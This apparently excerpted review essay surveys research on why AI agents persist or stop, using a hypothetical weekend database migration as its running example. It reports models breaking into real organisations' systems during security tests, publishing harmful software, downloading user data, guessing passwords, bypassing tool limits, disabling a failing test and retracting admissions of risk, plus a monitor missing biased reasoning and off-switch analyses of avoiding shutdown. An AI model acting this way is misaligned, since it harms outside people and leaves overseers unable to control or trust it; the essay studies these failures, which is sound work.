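Xiao and Yu then told some of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Sol opened the contrary evidence 39.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, though it opened the evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened it 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

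Opening more evidence helps a model that hasn't been reading it. GLM-5 was already reading it, so the instruction probably changed how GLM-5 weighed that evidence. In this task, reading both sides shows only that the sources disagree, and the model still has to identify firsthand records as more trustworthy. An instruction to argue against the leading hypothesis could do harm when that hypothesis is correct, as may have happened with MiniMax.

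The wrong idea in this experiment came from the user. When the model stated its own hypothesis before searching, the changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +9.5 points, and the only detectable one was an improvement. So the large losses may reflect trust in the user more than attachment to a belief. Such trust is still a risk for our agent if the company writes on Saturday, "I think it's the date format, can you check?"

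### A dead end in the record

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments more closely resembles the situation of an agent that has spent hours on a bad approach. In it, an agent had to find the organisation founded by the curator of a fictional event. One trail of documents led to the answer, while another, which started from the event's organising committee, did not.

Before the agent began, the researchers filled its record with ten searches along the dead-end trail, as if it had already made them. The agent could then take twelve actions of its own. The researchers counted a switch if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

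Any long record might distract a model, so the researchers also made a neutral history of irrelevant documents, with the same number of searches and results per page as the dead-end history and nearly the same length. If agents switched less after the dead-end history than after the neutral one, length couldn't explain the difference.

Qwen3-Next switched in every trial when it had no history, in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end, so the dead end itself accounts for a drop of 63.5 points. Seven other models had smaller drops, from 3.6 points for Luna to 17.4 for GLM-5, and MiniMax had none. The effect is fairly consistent but usually small, and every model except Qwen3-Next still switched in more than 80% of trials. Claude Fable 5 did not take part because its safety filter blocked the invented histories.

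The prompt may have contributed to it. After the invented searches, the user told the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off. When those searches had led to a dead end, an obedient agent would take this as a request to keep searching in the same direction.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered who had done the earlier searches. They gave the agent a list summarising the same searches and told it either that it had done them itself or that a previous assistant had. No model showed a detectable difference. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched slightly less after someone else's work, the opposite of what we would expect if it were attached to its own. But dead ends changed most models' behaviour so little that any effect of ownership would have been hard to detect.

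### Agents that have the evidence and carry on

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents software repairs that they could not finish without help. For example, the files that needed changing might be read-only and belong to an administrator. For each kind of obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what counted as enough evidence that an agent was stuck. With the read-only files, an agent had enough evidence once it had an edit refused and then either checked who owned the files or failed to change their permissions.

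Agents facing obstacles of this kind collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average, and then made an average of 39 more tool calls. Only a fifth of runs ended within ten steps of the agent having enough evidence, and about a third continued until the agent reached its 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had all the evidence by step 5 but kept retrying the edit, worked on a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test. In some runs, agents also tried to get around the restrictions, for instance by guessing passwords.

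The models differed greatly. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually continued until the budget ran out, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did.

An agent may have the evidence in its record without having concluded that it is stuck, and the researchers didn't ask the agents for probabilities. They also ran each task with an extra tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions on when to use it. In these runs, the agents gathered the evidence just as quickly, but the share that exhausted their budget fell to 6.7%. Of the help requests that the researchers rated, 99.7% described the obstacle fully. Many of the agents that carried on could therefore probably have recognised that they were stuck.

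The agents may have lacked a reason to stop. They could end a run by submitting their work as unverified, but they had not been told that an unfinished repair was acceptable. If extra attempts carry no penalty and stopping counts as failure, an agent will continue even when it correctly estimates that its chance of success is tiny.

### Confidence in the face of opposition

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and the models privately estimated their chance of winning after writing each speech. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. Only one side can win, so the estimates of two well-calibrated opponents should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

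In further debates, models faced identical copies of themselves, and their confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

The models gave each estimate before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so they had always read one more of their own speeches than of their opponent's. This could explain why their estimates started too high. It doesn't easily explain why the estimates then rose, because the imbalance matters less as speeches accumulate, and by the end a model had read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's.

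The models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates also did not choose which side to argue, so they had no original decision to defend. A person might come to believe an assigned position by arguing for it, and writing arguments for one side may be enough to raise a model's confidence, since those arguments become part of its input. All the models in these debates are now old.

Models sometimes resist opposition and sometimes give in too easily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, models choosing between two possible latitudes for a city received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the answer was hidden. Without advice, seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points.

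When the advice contradicted a hidden first answer, however, the model overreacted. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

Contrary advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. At that rate, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. After contrary advice, it switched in 85% of cases when its answer was hidden, but in only 39% when the answer was visible. Supporting advice moved its confidence by about the right amount.

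The two errors partly cancelled out. When the model received contrary advice, its final confidence was on average 30 points too low if its earlier answer was hidden and 9 points too high if that answer was visible. Simply hiding an agent's earlier conclusions from it might therefore replace overconfidence with greater underconfidence.

### Why written cases and working agents give different results

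The written investment cases mostly suggest that a model working alone will drop a failing project, while agents carrying out tasks often persist. One reason is that a written case puts the bad results in the prompt, whereas an agent may not look for them or may leave them unopened. Xiao and Yu compared the two situations directly by changing whether a document supporting the wrong answer came first. When agents had to search for and open documents, putting it first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 points. With all the evidence in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt also included evidence that a searching agent might never have opened.

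A written case also gives the model an explicit choice between investing and stopping. An agent in the middle of a job is normally choosing its next command, so it has to raise the question of stopping itself. Our agent might answer sensibly if the company asked on Saturday, "Should we abandon this migration?", but keep writing fixes all night if nobody asked.

Another difference is that Bose's cases described past investment in a sentence about money, whereas an agent's record shows it as a long series of searches or edits, each of which can lead the agent to do another like it.

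Models may also recognise a famous experiment and respond as a subject would be expected to. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line until the prompt described the task as a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. It then conformed in 83% of trials. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect, so recognition doesn't explain every result. Still, the possibility of recognition makes any single written case hard to interpret.

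The studies also tested different models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested language models on a game that researchers had designed to study how people persist with a goal for too long. Players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. Some models resembled people more than others, and most differed from the human average. A result from o4-mini or gpt-oss-120B alone is therefore weak evidence of how another model would behave, even on the same task.

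### Self-justification or the pull of the text

The usual explanation of Staw's result is self-justification. People who made a bad decision want to show themselves and others that it was sensible, so they persist more than people who inherited it. Language models might instead persist because they tend to continue the pattern of the text in their context, whoever wrote it. Changing only who made the decision helps distinguish these explanations.

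The latitude experiments provide the best evidence for something like self-justification. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma less willing to change its answer. Gemma also wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, because on an easy question about which number was even, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own.

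Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, show that a model can treat an answer as its own just because it is told it gave that answer. They had eight models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with a note giving the model's previous answer as a number it had not preferred. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer in 91% of trials, compared with 44% when the same answer was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In tests of the wording on four models, the effect depended mainly on the word "your".

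The effect Wang and Koch found must come from the text, because a model that never gave the answer has no past decision to justify. The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer in only 12% of trials when the note called it the model's own, about 5 points more than when it came from another AI. This difference between older and newer models may help explain why ownership mattered in the latitude experiments, which used older models, but not in Xiao and Yu's.

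| Experiment | What the researchers compared | The model's own | Someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini | Money given to a failing division, by who had chosen it | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Latitude questions, Gemma 3 | How often the model changed a first answer it could see | 13% | 33% |
| Wang and Koch, GPT-4o | How often it adopted a planted answer | 91% | 17% |
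| Xiao and Yu, ten models | Switching away from a dead end | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Wang and Koch then challenged the models that had adopted a planted answer with an argument for their original answer. Seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of these cases, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept it in 86%. Whether the planted answer was presented as the model's own memory or as someone's suggestion had affected how often models adopted it, but made no detectable difference to how often they kept it, among models with enough cases to compare.

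On balance, models seem to persist with a decision more because they are influenced by text already in their context than because they justify themselves as humans do. Older models in particular give a lot of weight to the parts of that text that show whose idea something was, but there is little sign that models persist to defend decisions they are responsible for.

The difference matters when someone else takes over. A new manager may find it easier to end a failing project because they have no earlier decision to defend. But a second agent that receives the first one's full record will read the same failed searches and may continue the same approach. If the company brings in a new agent on Saturday night, it would probably do better to pass on the rejected rows and the error log, but not the first agent's six hours of attempted fixes.

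## When new evidence concerns permission or the setting, not success

On Saturday our migration agent may get two similar error messages. In one, the new database rejects a row because its date is malformed. In the other, it rejects the agent's login because the company never gave the agent access to that table. The agent could probably get past both. But the first error is evidence about whether the migration will succeed, while the second is evidence only about whether the agent is allowed to do this part of it, and finding a workaround would not give it permission.

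Misplaced confidence about success mostly wastes effort. An agent that is too sure of its fix, as in the earlier example, makes a few extra tries. Misplaced confidence about a plan's premises can cost far more. Suppose the agent wants to wipe the scratch database and reload it. This saves an hour if the address really leads to the scratch copy, and costs 500 hours of recovery work if it leads to the live site. If the agent's credence that the address is right is $p$, wiping is worthwhile only if

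$$p \times 1 > (1 - p) \times 500,$$

which means above 99.8%. At 99%, the agent would lose about four hours on average. An agent that let its credence drift from 99% to 99.9% once it got to work would think the wipe was sensible, although checking the address takes seconds.

The contrast isn't perfect, since an agent that is too sure of success can also do damage by going ahead with Sunday's switch. But a wrong premise or a missing permission can hurt even people who have nothing to do with the job.

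### Models that took real systems for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had a fictional scenario in which it had to break into a particular machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up a partner company's test environment had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

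One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, reached the internet early in its run. It decided to get into its target by publishing harmful software in a public code library used by programmers everywhere. The model wrote that the bot protection on the library's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step, it noted that publishing the software on the real library would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems later installed the software, and the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

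The model could recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1% of its steps.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't been told that there was no internet access. But even strong trust in that statement should have weakened. Suppose the model was 99% sure of it, and each sign was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of a real system by $2^7 = 128$, from 1:99 to 128:99, which is a probability of 56%. The actual signs weren't independent, since a good enough simulation would produce all of them. But in a run of almost 1,900 steps, the model never systematically tested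 whether it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 steps and later to almost zero, before partly recovering towards the end. So the model's doubts faded as it worked, even as evidence mounted that it should have doubted more. The racetrack bettors, by contrast, seemed to become confident at the moment they decided.

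In one of these exchanges, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When Anthropic asked the model this kind of question after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. The question gave the model no new evidence about the target and only showed that its estimate was hard to reconcile with its actions.

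A more accurate belief would not have kept the model inside the test environment. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test environment just as often, in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. The model seems to have had no rule for targets that might be real.

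Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to get what it needed from its fictional target, it found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company and its users were real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to access the system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that it did not have permission.

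The replays show which belief mattered. The table gives the share in which Opus 4.7 went on to access or attack the company's system.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Share that continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

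Asking this model whether its target was real would have produced the right answer and protected nobody.

A third model, built by Anthropic for internal research, did test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and broke into an outside organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this was partly luck. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

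When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models had kept calling the systems simulated. In September it said it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the assigned one.

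The biased reasoning could mislead overseers too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a language model to look for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning. It flagged about half when Anthropic gave it only the actions and their results.

### Restrictions treated as obstacles

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged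 to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An agent may be right that a shortened link will get around a limit on its page-fetching tool. But the limit is also evidence about what someone wants, so the agent is wrong to treat it only as a fault to fix.

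The strength of that evidence depends on the restriction. Someone who charges a fee for data plainly doesn't want people to take it for free. A limit on a fetching tool might protect something important, or might exist only to save bandwidth. An agent often can't tell which, so it is better to ask than to guess. If the new database refuses our agent's login and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, it should report the refusal and continue with the other tables.

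### Why the models carried on

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents mainly to a false premise that the models were given by accident and believed. That explains how the models came to be on the internet, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly isolated. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model knew its target was real.

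A separate case also counts against it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The task was again set in a simulated network, so the model may have misjudged where the simulation ended, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

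Mythos 5 could probably recognise the evidence, at least when it saw the results fresh, since the copies judged 79% of them to be real. The difficulty came from what was already in its record. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It resembles the influence of an agent's own earlier text, which seemed to explain much of the persistence in the previous section's experiments.

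Training may also have taught the models to finish tasks by any means. Anthropic built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison on simulated scenarios, the released model had a median score of 4 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits had a median of 2.

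However, milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as Mythos 5's training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding them. Anthropic found no single root cause, but notes that many training tasks really are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

The most telling evidence on this point is how models behaved when they had a way out. In some replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In all of these replays, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into an outside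 organisation's system. These two models were willing to stop, but they had no working way to do so.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when their output had called the environment fake. Because it was fake, it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

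### What an agent gains by letting itself be stopped

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that shares its principal's goals has a reason to let itself be stopped. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

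Suppose our agent is considering deleting the old MySQL tables on Sunday. If the company wants them gone, deleting them is worth 2. If the company wants to keep them, deleting them is worth −10. The agent is certain that the deletion will work but unsure whether the company wants it.

| What the agent does | Company wants the tables gone | Company wants to keep them | Average if 90% sure they should go | Average if certain |
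|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them at once | 2 | −10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Proposes it and waits | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 90%, waiting gains the agent 1 point over its next best option, because the company will stop it exactly when deletion would be a mistake. In general, if the agent's credence that the company wants the tables gone is $p$, the gain is

$$\min\{2p,\; 10(1 - p)\}.$$

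An agent's gain from being open to correction shrinks to 0.1 when it is 99% certain what its principal wants, and disappears when it is 100% certain.

This result assumes that the person always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Even a small error rate matters when the agent is nearly certain. If whoever answers for the company is wrong 5% of the time, waiting is still much better at 90%, averaging 1.66 compared with 0.80 for deleting at once. But at 99%, waiting averages 1.876, slightly less than the 1.880 from deleting at once. An agent whose evidence supported 90% but whose credence had risen to 99% during execution would therefore stop asking, even though waiting was still much better.

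Such confidence can arise easily. Opus 4.7 once told Anthropic there was a 95% chance it was authorised, then withdrew that estimate when asked where the authorisation came from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what its evidence supports. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. This is another argument for letting an agent's credence follow the evidence, here about what its principal wants, rather than keeping the agent permanently unsure.

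The original analysis of the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the person's mistakes follow a particular curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the robot can lose its reason to accept shutdown if programmers make errors in the set of goals it considers possible.

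The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, and the best strategy then sometimes has an AI avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, if an agent has seen signs of a failing disk and can't explain them to the company in time, it might do better to copy the orders without waiting for an answer.

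A further objection is that the argument assumes the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether the person stops it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. So developers who want agents to stop when told can't rely on the agent's uncertainty alone, and probably need a rule that applies even when the agent is sure.

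### When stopping does damage

The off-switch game also involves a single decision, made before anything has happened. By 3:20 on Sunday morning, our agent may have moved half the live orders. If it stops then, the orders will be split between two systems, and the shop may send goods twice or not at all.

We earlier supposed that the switch gains the company 1 if it works and loses it 3 if it fails, so the agent should begin only if the chance of success is above 75%. Suppose that stopping halfway would cost 2. The agent should then finish if

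$$p - 3(1 - p) > -2,$$

which means above 25%. If trouble brings its credence down to 50%, finishing loses 1 on average and stopping loses 2. It should finish a switch that it would have refused to begin at those odds. This reason for continuing is separate from having less work left.

The threshold is lower because stopping would leave the switch half-finished, not because of how long the agent has been working. If the agent could undo the half-finished switch at a loss of 0.2, it should finish only if the chance of success were above 70%, almost the same threshold as before it began.

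An agent can abuse the argument that stopping is dangerous. Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand steps trying to get an account from which to publish its software, and it could have stopped at any of them without harming anyone. Before an agent continues on these grounds, it should be able to say exactly what would break if it stopped.

The lower threshold doesn't settle doubts about permission either. If the company writes at 3:20 that it never approved the switch, a high chance of success doesn't justify continuing, but stopping immediately would leave the orders split between systems. The agent should bring the orders back into one system, by whichever route does less harm and can be undone, and then wait.

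| Moment | If the agent is 50% sure of success | If it doubts a premise or its permission |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, before accepting | Turn the job down | Ask, since an answer costs only a few minutes |
| Saturday, on the scratch copy | Carry on | Check the address, or ask and work on other tables meanwhile |
| Sunday, with half the orders moved | Finish the switch | Get the orders into one system, then wait |
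| Sunday, before deleting the old tables | Keep them as a backup | Wait for an explicit yes |

The agent's estimate of success is 50% in every row, and it would report 50% every time.

### Developers' written rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to think and behave, treats timing in much the same way. It compares Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline it rather than stop halfway through. Claude should likewise raise concerns before starting a task where possible, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid losing time while waiting for a person, such as asking a question and working on something else, or making its choices easy to reverse. But it should take special care over destructive actions,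 because a pause is usually most worthwhile just before one.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real. Mythos 5 did the opposite a few months later, so a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions in the real world. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask questions where appropriate. This limits the advice in OpenAI's prompting guide that an uncertain agent should choose the most reasonable approach and continue. An agent should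 follow that advice when it is unsure how to convert a date column, but not when it is unsure whose database it is connected to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, models should seek clarification when they need it, avoid getting round restrictions indirectly, and support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down.

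It also has a rule that bears on the Mythos 5 incident. Models should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when a task looks like a simulation or someone has described it as one. This is a rule about acceptance, in Bratman's sense. A model can be 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and say so, but it must act as if other people's systems were real, so talking itself up from 95% to 99% confidence would not change what it is allowed to do.

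Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since a task's direct effects can be just as real. The rule also would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real but was mistaken about permission. The same revision lets users override the Model Spec's general guidance on controlling side effects, which they previously could not do.

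## Ways to build agents that persist and still stop

Besides writing rules for agents to follow, developers can build persistence and stopping into an agent's training, or into the software that runs it.

| Design | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agent to forecast its own results | The agent's credence | When it stops |
| Get the estimate from elsewhere | Who makes the estimate | The agent's own credence |
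| Turn doubts into checks or questions | What the agent does with a doubt | The credence behind the doubt |
| Fix a stopping rule before starting | When the agent stops | Its credence |
| Pair an optimistic executor with a realistic monitor | The executor's credence, and whose estimate counts | The evidence |

### Training the agent's own estimate

Hathidara trained agents to forecast their own results in text games, mainly one in which the agent types commands to do household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would eventually complete the task. The training worked like this:

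1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. The outcome of each attempt becomes the label for all its steps. If the agent said 80% at some step and the attempt later failed, that step counts as an 80% forecast of something that didn't happen.
3. Each step earns a reward of $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is one minus the forecast's Brier score.
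4. The agent also earns a reward for completing the task. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned more than the average for the six attempts.

If the true chance of success is $p$, the forecast earns on average

$$1 - p(1 - p) - (c - p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the agent's forecast, and it is zero when $c = p$. For a true chance of 70%, the table compares the average value of this reward with that of a simpler one, which subtracts the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

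| Stated confidence | Brier reward | Plain-distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The plain-distance reward would train the agent to claim certainty whenever success was more likely than not. Under the Brier reward, an agent that raised its confidence from 70% to 80% just because it had started work would lose a little reward at every step.

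If an agent were rewarded only for accurate forecasts, it could get a perfect score by forecasting a 0% chance of success and failing on purpose. Also rewarding success prevents this. If the agent's chance of success is $p$ when it tries, then trying and forecasting honestly gets an average reward of $p + 1 - p(1 - p) = 1 + p^2$, which is more than the 1 it gets for giving up whenever success is possible.

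Each of the four versions of the reward that Hathidara tested on live agents added a small term to spread the forecasts out or keep them away from 0 and 100%. One version favoured confidence near 50%, and at the strength he used, an agent with a 70% chance would have done best by saying about 64%.

Training cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had almost no calibration error. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

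The agent also got better at telling successes from failures. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because the agent recognised sooner which tasks it would fail. Before training, it had said exactly 50% on the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, he detected no improvement, but only 15 to 20 tasks had attempts of both kinds, so he could have missed a modest improvement. In a second text game, the agent improved on this comparison in the first few steps, but the gain faded later in the run.

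This training would therefore help our agent most on Friday, when it decides whether to take on the migration. On Saturday it is already clear that the job is hard, and the agent needs to detect whether this attempt has gone wrong.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that completed only about a fifth of its attempts. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to forecast a distant outcome without getting worse at its task. A leading coding agent might gain less, since it may already be able to predict roughly which jobs it will fail. It would also be impractical for most developers to run a weekend-long migration six times to produce one set of labels.

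### Getting the estimate from elsewhere

A company could instead ignore the agent's own estimate and ask another model, or a fresh copy of the same one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach. Models rated their own software patches, either in a new conversation or in the one where they had written them. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, and 0.92 one turn later. Rating in the original conversation raised scores most for patches that didn't work. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files.

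The difference came from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably help.

A fresh conversation removes this leniency, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. The observers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also started fresh, and on harder problems they barely beat chance.

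A fresh copy may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this matters. If two reviewers wrongly accept bad work at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same piece of bad work is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1)\,p_2(1 - p_2)}.$$

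Suppose the agent and its reviewer each accept 20% of bad work. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of it. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. A reviewer from a different family of models might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2%. A reviewer that accepts only 10% of bad work would lower the joint rate to 6.3% with the correlation still at 0.36.

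Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations among 15 open-weight models, as averages for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Mixing families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers extracted the models' judgements another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models were judging fixed claims, such as that one number is larger than another, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewing a migration.

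The company should therefore give more weight to a reviewer's accuracy than to which company built it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found that, for predicting whether an answer was correct, using a stronger model mattered more than using the model that gave the answer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more of the same mistakes as each other. In the example, the more accurate reviewer would still be the better choice if the correlation rose to 0.5, with a joint rate of 8%.

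The company loses little accuracy by not asking the agent itself whether it will succeed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's internal activations generally did about as well as those that used the model's own. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and no advantage in mathematics.

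Developers can also estimate an agent's chance of success from its activations, without asking the agent. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested this on three small coding models working on shell commands, database queries and Python problems. In all nine combinations of model and task, a classifier trained on activations predicted success best, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. The best method that used only the models' output scored 0.58 to 0.80. An agent can't sway such a classifier by sounding confident. However, the classifiers judged whole runs of at most ten turns, so the study doesn't show that they could warn a company partway through a weekend-long run.

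### Whether to continue, check or ask

An accurate confidence estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had an agent state its confidence in each action, explain its doubts, and keep both in its record. If its confidence fell below a threshold, usually between 80% and 95%, the agent stopped to address the doubts it had listed. It wrote three revised actions and chose among them based on its confidence in each and how much they agreed.

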